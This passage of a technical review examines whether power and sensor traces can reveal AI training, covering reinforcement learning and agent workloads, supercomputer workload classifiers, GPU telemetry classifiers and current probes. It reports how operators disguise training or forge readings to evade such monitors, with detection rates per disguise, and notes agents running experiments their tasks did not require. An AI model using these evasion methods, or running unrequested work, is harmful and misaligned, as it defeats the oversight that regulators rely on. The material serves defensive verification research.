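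Wang and colleagues found that long prompts hold a GPU at its power limit and produce the smallest changes in power of any request length they tried. A busy prefill group would then draw high power like a training run, but without the regular dips. Training that overlaps communication with computing can look similar. The two should then differ only in that separate prefill servers don't pause together, but confirming this would take fast power traces from a large prefill group.

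Bulk inference is harder to tell apart from training because it can be periodic. If a program keeps 32 requests in progress and every answer is the same length, all 32 start and finish together and the next 32 take their place, so prefill peaks return at regular intervals. Wang and colleagues call this interval the "batch-turnover period" and found that it is close to the average time a request takes. At 20 milliseconds per token, answers of 200 tokens would give a period of about four seconds, which is also the estimated period of NLR's fine-tuning job on 16 nodes.

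This regularity depends on the answers having similar lengths. If the lengths vary, requests finish at different times and the cycle fades. Cycles on different servers also don't line up unless something makes the servers start together, so a large site running bulk jobs may show much less of a cycle than a single server.

### Reinforcement learning

A growing part of training is mostly text generation. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model generates the next answers. Generation during training is the same kind of work as decode in serving.

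Published estimates of the share of reinforcement learning time spent generating answers vary a lot. *History Rhymes*, a 2025 paper on speeding up this training, reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour et al., 2026) reports 49% with ordinary answer lengths and 58% with longer ones, measured on a model with 32 billion weights.

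How this affects the power trace depends on how the operator arranges the GPUs. Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, a paper from NVIDIA, compare three arrangements:

- With shared GPUs, all of them generate answers, then all of them train, and so on. The whole group changes its power at the same moments.
- With separate groups that take turns, one group generates while the other waits, and then they swap. Waiting GPUs still draw power.
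- With asynchronous groups, both work at once. The training group learns from slightly older answers while the generating group writes new ones.

The cycle should be much slower than in ordinary training. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a model with 27 billion weights generated about 48 tokens per second when answering one request at a time. At that speed, an answer of 4,096 tokens, the length limit in many of NVIDIA's runs, takes about 85 seconds. If the GPUs take turns, they all have to wait for the longest answer, so a full cycle could well last more than a minute. A detector that looks for a repeating pattern near one cycle per second would miss it, although the training phase may still contain several faster iterations. Power should also fall step by step during the generation phase as answers are completed. *History Rhymes* reports that the first GPU to finish in each round sits idle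 for about 76% of that phase.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, a 2026 study of the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models, reports that GPUs generating answers drew about 600 W each, close to their maximum. A separate group of GPUs that updated the weights drew only 130 to 220 W each, because they spent much of the time waiting for new answers. This is the opposite of the usual expectation that training draws more power than inference. A verifier who measured only this second group might conclude that the GPUs were almost idle.

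Asynchronous reinforcement learning may be the hardest arrangement to recognize. The generating group would look like a steadily loaded inference service, and its power draw would partly hide the training group's pattern when the two are measured together. In one version, generation pauses briefly whenever new weights arrive, which might leave small, regular dips in power. These expectations are based on how the parts work. Sharma and colleagues aimed to save energy and did not test whether an outsider could recognize the workload.

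Their results do show that ordinary energy saving can change the signature. They lowered the GPUs' clock speeds separately for generation and training. On H100s divided into groups that take turns, the best settings used 24% to 28% less energy per token and slowed the work by less than 1.4%. Much of the saving came from GPUs that had been waiting at unnecessarily high clock speeds. An operator therefore has a good financial reason to lower clock speeds, which would change the height of the power steps between phases, so a verifier's earlier recordings would no longer match.

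### Training that synchronizes rarely

In low-communication training, groups of chips each train their own copy of the model for many iterations before combining results, instead of combining gradients in every iteration. Developers can use it to spread a run over distant sites with slower connections. Neither the NLR dataset nor LLM-PowerTrace includes power measurements of such a run, so its likely signature has to be inferred from the parts of the run.

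The chips inside each group still synchronize in every iteration, so each group should keep its own cadence. Different groups would drift out of step between the rare times they combine results. In the earlier example of a 100 MW cluster, dividing one job into 16 equal groups with unrelated timing would reduce the typical fluctuation to a quarter. The groups would also run at slightly different speeds, which would widen the spectral line.

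If each group fills its own data center, the facility meter at each one would record the pattern of a smaller but otherwise normal, fully synchronized training job. If all the groups share a site, the meter would record the weaker combined pattern. Power might also dip across all the groups whenever they exchange results, but these exchanges could be minutes or hours apart.

### AI agents that use tools

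In a coding agent, a language model generates the next step and then ordinary software carries it out, for example by searching files or running tests. Luo and colleagues recorded the power of an agent working through 50 programming tasks, one at a time, with its model running on the two Blackwell GPUs. Combined GPU power was about 800 W while the model was generating and fell to about 150 W during tool use. The CPUs stayed busy and drew 333 W on average, so the whole server's power fell by a much smaller fraction than the GPUs' power did.

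This pattern is almost invisible in average power. The server drew an average of 1,406 W while running the agent and 1,375 W while serving 16 requests per second. Average GPU power was 785 W, so close to the peak that the pauses must have taken up only a few percent of the time. The pauses would be more prominent with slower tools, such as long test runs, and less prominent on a server shared by many agents, where one agent's request can run during another's pause.

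Agents that do AI research also start training jobs. The agent's own model often runs in a different data center, so the local power trace mainly shows the agent's experiments. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 32 GPUs for 104 hours to improve a small language model. The agents used Claude Opus 5.5 and started 500 jobs. Of the available GPU time, 54% went to training, 17% to generating new training examples and 22% to evaluating models.

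But most of that training, 40% of all GPU time, was reinforcement learning. If half of the reinforcement learning time went into generating answers, in line with the lower of Gholipour et al.'s measurements, the GPUs spent about 59% of the available time running models and 34% updating weights. The typical reinforcement learning job lasted 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes, so a meter would record a different kind of workload several times a day.

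GPU idle time depends on the software around the agent. In Athanor, which starts jobs in the background and notifies the agent when they finish, GPUs stood idle waiting for an agent less than 1% of the time. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on eight models without this feature and found GPUs idle 26% of the time. Another 22% of the time went to experiments that the task didn't require. The GPUs in this test were simulated by replaying the timing and results of earlier runs, so it provides no information about power.

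The scale can also be very small. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a 2026 case study of one research agent, covers about 150 training jobs over ten weeks. The jobs used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours in total, equivalent to running fewer than two GPUs continuously over that period. A facility meter could not distinguish that load from the rest of a large site's power use.

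These three studies track GPU time rather than power, so the power signature of agent experimentation again has to be inferred. Power would probably rise and fall in irregular steps as jobs start and finish, with stretches that resemble idling, bulk inference or a small training run. Single-GPU jobs would add almost no iteration cycle, while larger jobs would each add their own. If the 100,000 chips in the earlier example were running 12,500 unrelated training jobs on eight GPUs each, their typical combined fluctuation would be about 130 kW, compared with the 30 MW swing of one synchronized job.

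Human researchers would leave a power trace similar to that of agents. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* attributes 82% of the GPU time behind Olmo 3 to development work and the rest to the final training runs. So a power trace full of short, irregular jobs doesn't show whether people or agents started them.

No published classifier appears to have a separate class for agent experimentation. A classifier with only "training" and "inference" labels would have to switch between them from job to job, and perhaps within a single reinforcement learning job. If a rule limited the total computation used to develop a model, the verifier would need to add up all of these phases, including those in which the GPUs were only generating text.

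## Recognizing programs on supercomputers from power alone

Supercomputer centers tried to identify programs by their power draw years before anyone suggested using power draw to enforce limits on AI. They wanted to know whether people were using expensive machines for the work they had applied to do. In 2014, a researcher used supercomputers belonging to the US National Science Foundation to mine bitcoin. Job logs often record only a file name, which may not identify the program, and detailed software monitoring slows the machines down.

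### One sensor for a whole rack

Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tested whether a single sensor could identify the programs running on a rack of 36 ordinary CPU nodes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The sensor, a smaller version of the PMUs that utilities use, recorded the rack's current 120 times a second. Copos and Peisert ran 12 scientific benchmark programs 50 times each and trained a classifier on the recordings. They had to drop two programs that finished too quickly.

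They measured success with precision and recall. Precision is the share of samples labeled as a given program that came from that program. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of a program's samples that got the right label.

| Program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MiniFE (three simulation codes) | 100% | 100% |
| BT (equation solver) | 94% | 97% |
| LU (equation solver) | 89% | 100% |
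| SP (equation solver) | 94% | 84% |
| MG (equation solver) | 100% | 55% |
| EP (independent calculations) | 51% | 76% |
| CG (equation solver) | 50% | 3% |
| IS (sorting) | 17% | 100% |

The three simulation codes drew much more current than the rest, which made them easy to recognize. EP drew almost constant power and had no pattern to learn. The classifier found every sample of the sorting program, but about five out of six samples it labeled as that program came from something else.

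A rack usually runs several jobs at once. Copos and Peisert simulated this by adding separately recorded traces, which works because the currents of different nodes add up. With the traces of ten other programs added, the classifier still recognized MiniFE with about 93% precision and recall, but lighter programs became much harder to identify. Precision fell more than recall, so the extra jobs mainly caused false alarms. This is encouraging for a verifier looking for one very large training run, but much less so for one looking for a small run at a busy site.

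### From a trace to a label

Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on a different kind of computer in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*. They used an IBM server with two CPUs and left its accelerator cards idle. The server's built-in power readings were too coarse, so they connected external meters between the server and the wall socket. Their method has five steps:

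1. **Record the power.** The meters took 200 readings a second from each of the server's four power supplies, and the team added the four together.
2. **Cut the trace into windows.** Each window lasted four seconds and a new one began every second. The team paired neighboring windows to capture patterns that extend beyond one window.
3. **Compute features.** Features are numbers that summarize the readings. They included the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation, along with the three strongest frequencies and their strengths.
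4. **Put the features on the same scale.** The formula x′ = (x − min) / (max − min) converts each feature to a number between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest values in the training examples.
5. **Find the nearest known example.** The classifier calculates the distance between the new features and those of every labeled example, then assigns the label of the closest one.

The usual distance between two samples is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their features. Suppose an unknown sample averages 1,000 W and has its strongest frequency at 1 Hz. One known program averages 1,040 W at 1 Hz, and another averages 1,000 W at 3 Hz. Without scaling, the distances are 40 and 2, so the classifier picks the second program even though its rhythm is three times as fast. If the training examples span 800 W in average power and 4 Hz in frequency, dividing each difference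 by its feature's range gives distances of 0.05 and 0.5, and the classifier picks the first program. In Köhler and colleagues' tests, scaling raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 95.4%.

Window length matters too, because features can only describe a repeating pattern if the window is longer than one repetition. A four-second window would cover several iterations of a training run that repeats every second, but less than half an iteration of NLR's fine-tuning job on two nodes, where each iteration took roughly ten seconds.

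The team tested six benchmark programs of the same kind. The F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), averaged 98% across the programs when each always ran in the same configuration. The score dropped to 85% in a second experiment, which used versions written for a different method of parallel computing and varied how many processes ran at once. It improved when the team gave each configuration its own label, which suggests that one program can have several signatures.

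The classifier could also tell the two parallel computing methods apart, with an F1 score of 88%. So a signature may depend on how a program is written as well as on what it calculates. A verifier who had learned to recognize an operator's training software might have to start again after a major rewrite.

### Programs that match no known class

A nearest-neighbor classifier always returns one of the labels it has learned, however distant the closest example is, so it will mislabel any program that nobody has recorded before. Copos and Peisert suggested raising an alert when a job matches no known program and having a person inspect it, but they tested only programs their classifier had already learned.

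In *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory describe a classifier they built that can label a job "unknown". They started with about 200,000 jobs that ran on the Summit supercomputer in 2021. Nobody had labeled these jobs by their power pattern, so the team had to find the classes in the data.

They averaged each job's power over its nodes and over ten-second intervals, then computed 186 features, including the average power in each quarter of the job and the number of rises and falls of different sizes. A neural network condensed the features to ten numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped jobs whose numbers were close together. The team discarded groups that were very small or mixed different patterns, which left 119 classes containing about 60,000 jobs.

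They then trained a second network to place jobs of the same class near a common center. For a new job x, the network computes a position f(x) and the distance to the nearest class center c:

d(x) = min over all classes j of ‖f(x) − cⱼ‖

If d(x) is larger than a chosen threshold, the job is labeled "unknown". Otherwise it is assigned to the nearest class. A low threshold labels many familiar jobs "unknown", while a high one puts unfamiliar jobs in existing classes.

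In tests on later months, the classifier correctly marked 82% to 91% of unfamiliar jobs as unknown. After training on nine months of data, it correctly classified 87% of familiar jobs during the following week but only 49% over the following three months. The team's solution is to repeat the clustering every three or four months and have a person check each proposed new class. These figures leave out the roughly 140,000 jobs that did not fit any class.

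Scher and Thiergart prefer to record permitted work first and look for departures later, which would require something like this "unknown" option. The Oak Ridge results suggest that honest operators would often depart from the recorded work, because their workloads change within months. A new climate model and a forbidden training run would both be labeled unknown, so the label could justify an inspection but not an accusation.

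The classes alone are weak evidence of whether a job involves AI. Most machine learning jobs on Summit fell into the compute-intensive, high-power classes, and so did most aerodynamics jobs. Ten-second averages also remove the rhythm of one-second iterations, which might have helped to distinguish the two kinds of job.

### Telling one neural network from another

In the first large public test on AI workloads, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 labeled jobs and invited others to beat their results. The jobs trained 26 types of neural network, mostly for images, on nodes with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs each. The task was to identify the type of network from one minute of readings.

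Each recording in the challenge contained six GPU sensor readings besides power: two temperatures, two measures of how busy the chip was, and the amounts of free and used memory. The best classifier condensed each one-minute recording to 28 numbers that describe how the seven readings varied together. It was 93% accurate on a minute from the middle of a job. On the first minute, the best result was 83%, perhaps because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network.

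These accuracies may be somewhat too high. One job often used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced over 17,000 recordings. Tang and colleagues split the recordings 80/20 into training and test data, but don't say whether they kept each job's recordings together. If recordings from the same job ended up in both sets, the classifier was partly recognizing jobs it had already seen.

Even so, the result shows that training jobs can have quite different signatures. The variance of power draw was among the three most useful features in one of the team's classifiers. Differences between training jobs could hinder a verifier, who needs to recognize all training as one category, including training runs for models that didn't exist when the classifier was built.

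### Why average power is a poor test

Average power did not reliably separate training from inference in the NLR and Microsoft measurements, and it is no better at separating AI from other scientific computing. *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* (Govind, Bhalachandra and colleagues, 2023) found that traditional simulations on Perlmutter, a supercomputer with GPUs in Berkeley, typically drew more power on average than machine learning jobs. A threshold on average power would therefore flag the simulations first.

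The machine learning jobs did have a distinctive rhythm, with power fluctuating when training moved from one epoch (a full pass over the training data) to the next. This cycle is much slower than the iteration cadence, since each epoch contains many iterations. It's also less useful for recognizing the largest language models, because developers often train them on most of their data only once.

Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter*, found that GPU nodes at a Dutch computing center made up 15% of the machines but used 39% of the energy. By these figures, a GPU node used about 3.6 times as much energy as a CPU node. Over 90% of the jobs on the GPU nodes were machine learning, while other scientific work ran mainly on CPU nodes, so the difference comes largely from the hardware. On Perlmutter, where simulations can also use GPUs, simulations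 use more power than machine learning.

An average also discards how power changes over time, which is the most informative part of the trace. According to *Analysis of Power Consumption and GPU Power Capping for MILC* (2024), 65% of the variation in Perlmutter's power comes from changes over time within individual jobs. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single average, median or peak can characterize a program, so they grouped 18 GPU programs by how often power reaches each level.

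One of their examples, a materials science simulation called LSMS, has a power rhythm that could be mistaken for AI training. LSMS does most of its work on the CPU and uses the GPU for only one step. The GPU stays near idle, at about 170 W, and then jumps above its power limit in short bursts. This cycle repeats every few tens of seconds, and some large training jobs have iterations of similar length, so both could produce a spectral line in the same range.

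### Detecting cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest parallel to hidden training, since it takes a lot of computation and some people do it secretly on other people's computers. Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues looked for it using hardware performance counters, which are registers in a processor that count events such as failed memory lookups (*Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, 2019). The counters give more detail than a power meter, but only the computer's own software can read them.

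The team recorded 11 mining algorithms and 11 other demanding tasks, such as video encoding and molecular simulation, on two laptops. A classifier separated mining from the other tasks with 99.9% to 100% accuracy, using as little as five seconds of data. Mining is easy to recognize because it constantly repeats one calculation. The classifier also recognized bitcoin mining software it had not seen before, because every bitcoin miner must run the same core algorithm. However, signatures recorded on one processor model did not work on another.

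Gangwal and colleagues assume that miners won't disguise their work. Extra calculations could blur the signature, but they would slow mining and reduce its profit. This argument is weaker for AI training. As Scher and Thiergart pointed out, a state that wanted a forbidden model could afford a disguise. Training software also varies much more than a mining algorithm, which has to produce results that the rest of the cryptocurrency network will accept.

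### What the early classifiers left untested

None of these classifiers had to separate training from inference. The MIT challenge contained only training workloads, and its only language models were BERT and DistilBERT, which are tiny by current standards. Its recordings came from individual GPUs, so they could not show what a facility meter would measure when thousands of chips run in sync. Summit ran large jobs, but the Oak Ridge team's averaging removed power fluctuations shorter than ten seconds.

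The people whose jobs these researchers recorded also had no reason to hide them. Copos and Peisert explicitly excluded users who try to evade detection. Newer classifiers identify non-AI work as well as training and inference, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) also covers operators who try to deceive the classifier.

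## Classifying GPUs from their built-in sensors

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have sensors that report power, temperature and activity to software on the same machine. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip, and the readings contain no weights or training data. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a June 2026 workshop paper, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari tested whether such readings are enough to recognize training, including training an operator has disguised.

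### Nine signals, once a second

The nine signals were power, temperature, how busy the chip and its memory were, memory in use, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari recorded them during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, on machines with up to eight GPUs.

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 | Image networks, language models with up to 70 billion weights, LoRA fine-tuning |
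| Disguised training | 421 | Training made to look like inference or non-AI work |
| Inference | 352 | Mostly language models, some image and speech models |
| Non-AI work and idling | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering |

The whole collection took about 117 GPU-hours, or an average of five minutes of GPU time per run. The runs did not include reinforcement learning or agent experimentation, and Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test inference servers with many simultaneous users.

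The recordings were split into 30-second windows, and 166 features were computed for each. These included averages and spreads, the growth of memory use, and autocorrelation, which measures how closely a signal resembles itself a few seconds earlier. One reading per second is too slow to capture iterations that repeat about once per second, so the classifier has to rely on slower patterns and on signals other than power.

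The classifier is a random forest made up of 400 decision trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the examples and classifies a window through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the GPU is training.

The version meant for deployment classifies workloads in two stages. It first uses all the features to separate AI from other work. It then separates training from inference without the features that describe absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. The second stage therefore depends on how the signals change over time, which makes it harder to fool by imitating the power level of a different chip.

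Rahman and Tajdari also tried a fixed rule based on arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. They tested 286 non-training configurations on one type of H100, and 101 fell within the range typical of training. Many of these were prefill or image recognition with large batches, which keep the arithmetic units busy much as training does.

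Because the classifier uses nine signals, its accuracy doesn't show how much a verifier could learn from power alone. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* offers some evidence from a single GPU. Its classifier learned only from power traces of Llama training runs and then measured how far other traces were from them. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close, while inference and the training of an image network were farther away. BERT, an older kind of language model, was near the boundary. So language-model training may have a recognizable power pattern, but a verifier trying to catch every kind of training would need more examples.

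### Accuracy on known and unknown work

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labeled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training. They present these figures as a baseline without disguises, but the test covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included nearly all the disguised ones. The classifier had probably also learned from other runs with the same disguises, because the test only ensured that no single run was used for both learning and testing.

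On undisguised work alone, the classifier was 100% accurate on new runs after training on data from all nine GPU models. It averaged 97.6% accuracy when Rahman and Tajdari left one workload out of the training data and tested the classifier on it.

The classifier also worked on GPU models it hadn't been trained on. When trained on eight models and tested on the ninth, it was 100% accurate for every model except the B200, for which the paper gives 99.4% in one place and 99.8% in another. This test was probably easier than it sounds, because the training data included many of the same programs running on other GPUs. Training on only one GPU model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% between data-center models but often fell below 50% when the classifier was trained on a consumer GPU and tested on a data-center GPU. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a variety of data-center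 chips, but perhaps not from every new one.

### False alarms in a large fleet

If a site used 100,000 GPUs only to serve models, a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 3,060 of them in every 30-second window. A day has 2,880 separate windows, so the classifier would raise about 8.8 million wrong flags a day.

Most flags in the test were correct because training was so common. The reported rates imply that it made up about 54% of the windows. If only 1,000 of the site's 100,000 GPUs were training, the classifier would flag about 989 of them in each window but also about 3,030 of the other 99,000, so only about one flag in four would be correct.

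A verifier could wait for several flags in a row before raising an alarm. If the errors in different windows were independent, the chance of five wrong flags in a row would be

0.0306⁵ ≈ 0.000000027

Across 100,000 GPUs, that would be about 0.003 false alarms every two and a half minutes. The detection rate would fall from 98.9% to about 95% (0.989⁵).

But the errors are probably not independent. Accuracy was 98.15% with five-second windows and stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. If most errors came from random fluctuations, longer windows should have removed many more of them. Some programs probably resemble training for as long as they run, so testing them again would give the same wrong result.

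The classifier may also make the same error on many GPUs at once, because a large site often runs the same model on thousands of them. When the operator switches to a new model, the classifier might go from flagging almost none of the GPUs one day to flagging most of them the next. Counting how many GPUs are flagged at the same time would not solve this. A better remedy would be to record sensor readings while the new model runs and add them to the classifier's examples of inference, but the verifier would have to be sure that the readings really came from inference.

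Another option is to raise the threshold, so that the classifier flags a GPU only when it assigns training a very high probability. This reduces false alarms but misses more training, especially disguised training that already looks ambiguous. Changing the threshold in either direction doesn't make the classifier better at separating the two kinds of work. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to prefer a low threshold and cloud companies a high one.

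The test was also too small to confirm a very low false-alarm rate. Reducing false alarms to ten per window would require a rate of 0.01%. At that rate, the test's roughly 12,000 windows without training would be expected to produce only about one false alarm. A verifier would need far more recordings of ordinary serving, especially from busy servers with many users, to know whether a new threshold worked.

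### Five rounds of disguise and detection

To test the classifier against a dishonest operator, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they designed disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, measured how often it still detected training, and retrained it with the new examples. The disguises fell into 20 families.

After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise 100% of the time. This is little evidence of how well it would detect a new disguise, so Rahman and Tajdari also left out one family at a time, trained the classifier on the others, and tested it on the missing family.

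| Round | General kind of disguise | Detected by the existing classifier | Detected after training on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing the chip's level of activity | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining disguises on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguising training across several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
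| 5 | Using knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The last column averages 95.2% over the 18 families from the first four rounds, and 92.2% with the two from round 5 included. These averages count every family equally, but an operator who could test several disguises would use the one that worked best, so the lowest figures matter more. One family reduced detection to 59% even without inside knowledge of the classifier.

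The figures in the last column also depend on the verifier having already collected similar disguises. When an operator tries a new kind of disguise, the result may be closer to the figures in the third column. In round 5, the best disguise avoided detection 94% of the time until Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on other disguises of that kind.

They call the fifth round a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. But an operator might get the classifier without stealing it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests publishing the design of monitoring systems so that AI developers can see what information leaves their chips. Countries that agreed to monitor each other might also insist on inspecting the method. In those cases, operators would normally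 know the classifier, and the fifth-round results would be the most relevant.

Detection was lowest in that round for LoRA fine-tuning, at 43%. LoRA updates so few weights that its signature is weak, and mixing it with other work weakens the signature further. When the operator fine-tuned the full model instead, detection was 87%. A rule against training very large models from scratch would therefore be easier to monitor than a rule against modifying existing models.

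The multi-GPU results are the most encouraging, because a large training run needs thousands of chips. Detection was at least 99.6% for all four multi-GPU families. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to traffic between GPUs, which has a different pattern in training than in inference. The nine signals don't include NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, so the classifier can only have detected that traffic through its effects on those signals.

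However, these tests used at most eight GPUs in one machine and came before the round in which the disguises drew on knowledge of the classifier. All the disguises also used PyTorch, a standard AI programming framework. Rahman and Tajdari did not test operators who write their own low-level GPU code, which could give them finer control over the chip's activity.

Disguising a workload takes extra time or computing power. If training gets a tenth of each chip's time, the run takes ten times as long or needs ten times as many chips. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that this would be uneconomical for the largest models, but they leave measuring the cost of avoiding detection to future work. The loss would be smaller if the operator used the rest of the time for inference it needed to do anyway.

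### Whether energy gives training away

Rahman and Tajdari argue that the one difference between training and inference that an operator can't disguise is the energy used per token. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and inference needs only the forward pass. Training on a token should therefore use about three times as much energy as running the same model on it. An operator can spread this energy over time or train less, but can't remove it without giving up the weight updates.

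The argument is sound for a fixed number of tokens, but a power meter doesn't count tokens. If e is the energy of a forward pass for one token, and a GPU runs inference on I tokens and trains on T tokens, its total energy is

E = e × (I + 3T)

Suppose a meter records enough energy for 400 million forward passes. That energy could have gone to 400 million tokens of inference, 133 million tokens of training, or many combinations of the two. If the verifier also knows that the GPU processed 200 million tokens in total, only one combination fits: 100 million tokens of inference and 100 million of training. Without an independent token count, the operator can claim to have served 400 million tokens, and the energy reading will be consistent with that claim.

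The verifier would also need to know e, which depends on how the operator runs the model. In Luo and colleagues' serving tests, GPU energy per generated token fell from about 1.65 joules at 1 request per second to 0.54 at 16 requests per second. This threefold difference occurred without any training and is as large as the difference the argument relies on. Energy per operation also varies, for instance with clock speed.

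A workload that uses more energy per token doesn't necessarily draw more power. A GPU running at its power limit can draw the same power in training as in inference but process fewer tokens per second in training. Rahman and Tajdari cite Microsoft's clusters, where training drew more power than inference, but in NLR's tests inference drew more.

The classifier's results don't much support the energy argument either. Rahman and Tajdari added a cumulative energy feature in round 3 and say it helped catch difficult disguises. But they also write that the deployed version separates training from inference using only the shape and rhythm of the signals. Its success at that stage must then come from changes over time, which an operator may be able to alter, and not from energy use, which is harder to avoid.

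### When the operator can forge the readings

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, because a customer usually controls only the programs on a rented GPU, while the company controls the machine itself. A regulator monitoring the company cannot safely assume this, because the company could replace the readings with invented ones, or with a recording of real inference, without disguising the training itself.

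*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that the H100 cannot keep a sealed log of its activity and that software with enough control over the machine can reset, forge or suppress its counters. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which protects data and code from the owner of the machine, is only a partial defense. NVIDIA did not design it to resist advanced physical attacks, and researchers have already broken it at low cost.

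An outside power meter can catch some forgeries. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared 13,571 pairs of readings from the plug and the GPU. During undisguised work, wall power rose by about 0.97 W for each additional watt the GPU reported, so an operator who reported much less power than the GPU drew would create a visible mismatch between the two readings. The plug also detected CPU activity, which the GPU's sensors could not measure. Some disguises used the CPU so heavily that the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 W, compared with 68 to 80 W during ordinary AI and scientific work. But a wall meter can't check the GPU's memory or activity readings, and a replayed recording of inference would pass if it showed the same power as the hidden training.

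Rahman and Tajdari therefore list three protections that monitored chips would need:

1. The monitoring software must be able to read the sensors through a path that the operator can't alter.
2. A key stored in the hardware must sign the readings, with a safeguard against replaying old ones.
3. The chip must verify the monitoring software when it starts, so that the operator can't install a version that labels everything as inference.

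O'Gara and colleagues propose "secure meters", versions of today's counters that users can't reset. They warn that existing secure hardware isn't designed to withstand an owner with unsupervised physical access. A cryptographic signature proves which chip sent a reading, but it can't correct a false reading from a tampered sensor. Enclosures that detect tampering could help, but even a low rate of false alarms per chip could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands. Major changes to chip design could take several years to reach production, while the number of unprotected chips keeps growing.

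### What chips could prove in 2026

NVIDIA's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in 2026. According to NVIDIA, the GPU measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a key on the chip. NVIDIA's servers then compare the result with the expected values, daily or on demand. This process, called attestation, works on the company's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older H100.

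Attestation shows that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware, but not what it is computing. The power and temperature readings in Fleet Intelligence come from a separate program on the operator's own machine. NVIDIA described this data as "customer managed and customizable" when it announced the service in December 2025. According to an answer to *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* on NVIDIA's developer forum, GPU attestation doesn't directly check the driver, the software that the rest of the machine uses to communicate with the GPU. A genuine chip with authentic firmware could therefore be connected to a machine that reports false readings.

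Current policy focuses on where chips are rather than what they do. NVIDIA introduced the service as optional, but *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must now use it to prove where their GPUs are. The proposed US Chip Security Act would also require ways to verify the location of advanced AI chips. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays a congressman's account that NVIDIA representatives privately called the bill's measures feasible, although the semiconductor industry's trade association had called them "potentially infeasible". Neither NVIDIA's requirement nor the bill would give a verifier trustworthy power readings.

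Monfared and colleagues tested an approach that does not need trustworthy sensors. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh calculation, such as a large matrix multiplication, and measures how long the correct answer takes to arrive. A GPU that is busy with other work should take longer. Another test times data access to check whether data is in the GPU's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere is slower. These tests use power and computing time, and Monfared and colleagues describe the results as rough indicators rather than proof. A delay might reveal that a supposedly idle GPU is working, but it would not show whether the work is training or inference, since both would slow the answer.

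*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also calls for sensor readings that an operator can't forge, but it describes a method that needs no changes to the chip, in which the verifier attaches a current probe to the GPU's power supply.

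## Classifying one GPU from a current probe on its supply cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, a September 2026 paper, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp tried using the current in the GPU's supply cable, which an operator's software can't forge as it can telemetry. They read this one signal about ten million times a second, whereas Rahman and Tajdari read nine signals once a second.

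### How the probe works

The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wire that closes around a cable without cutting it. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too and induces a voltage in the coil, which electronics convert into a reading of the current. The coil has no connection to the GPU's software, so if the verifier owns the coil and the recorder, an operator who wants a different trace has to change what the chip is doing.

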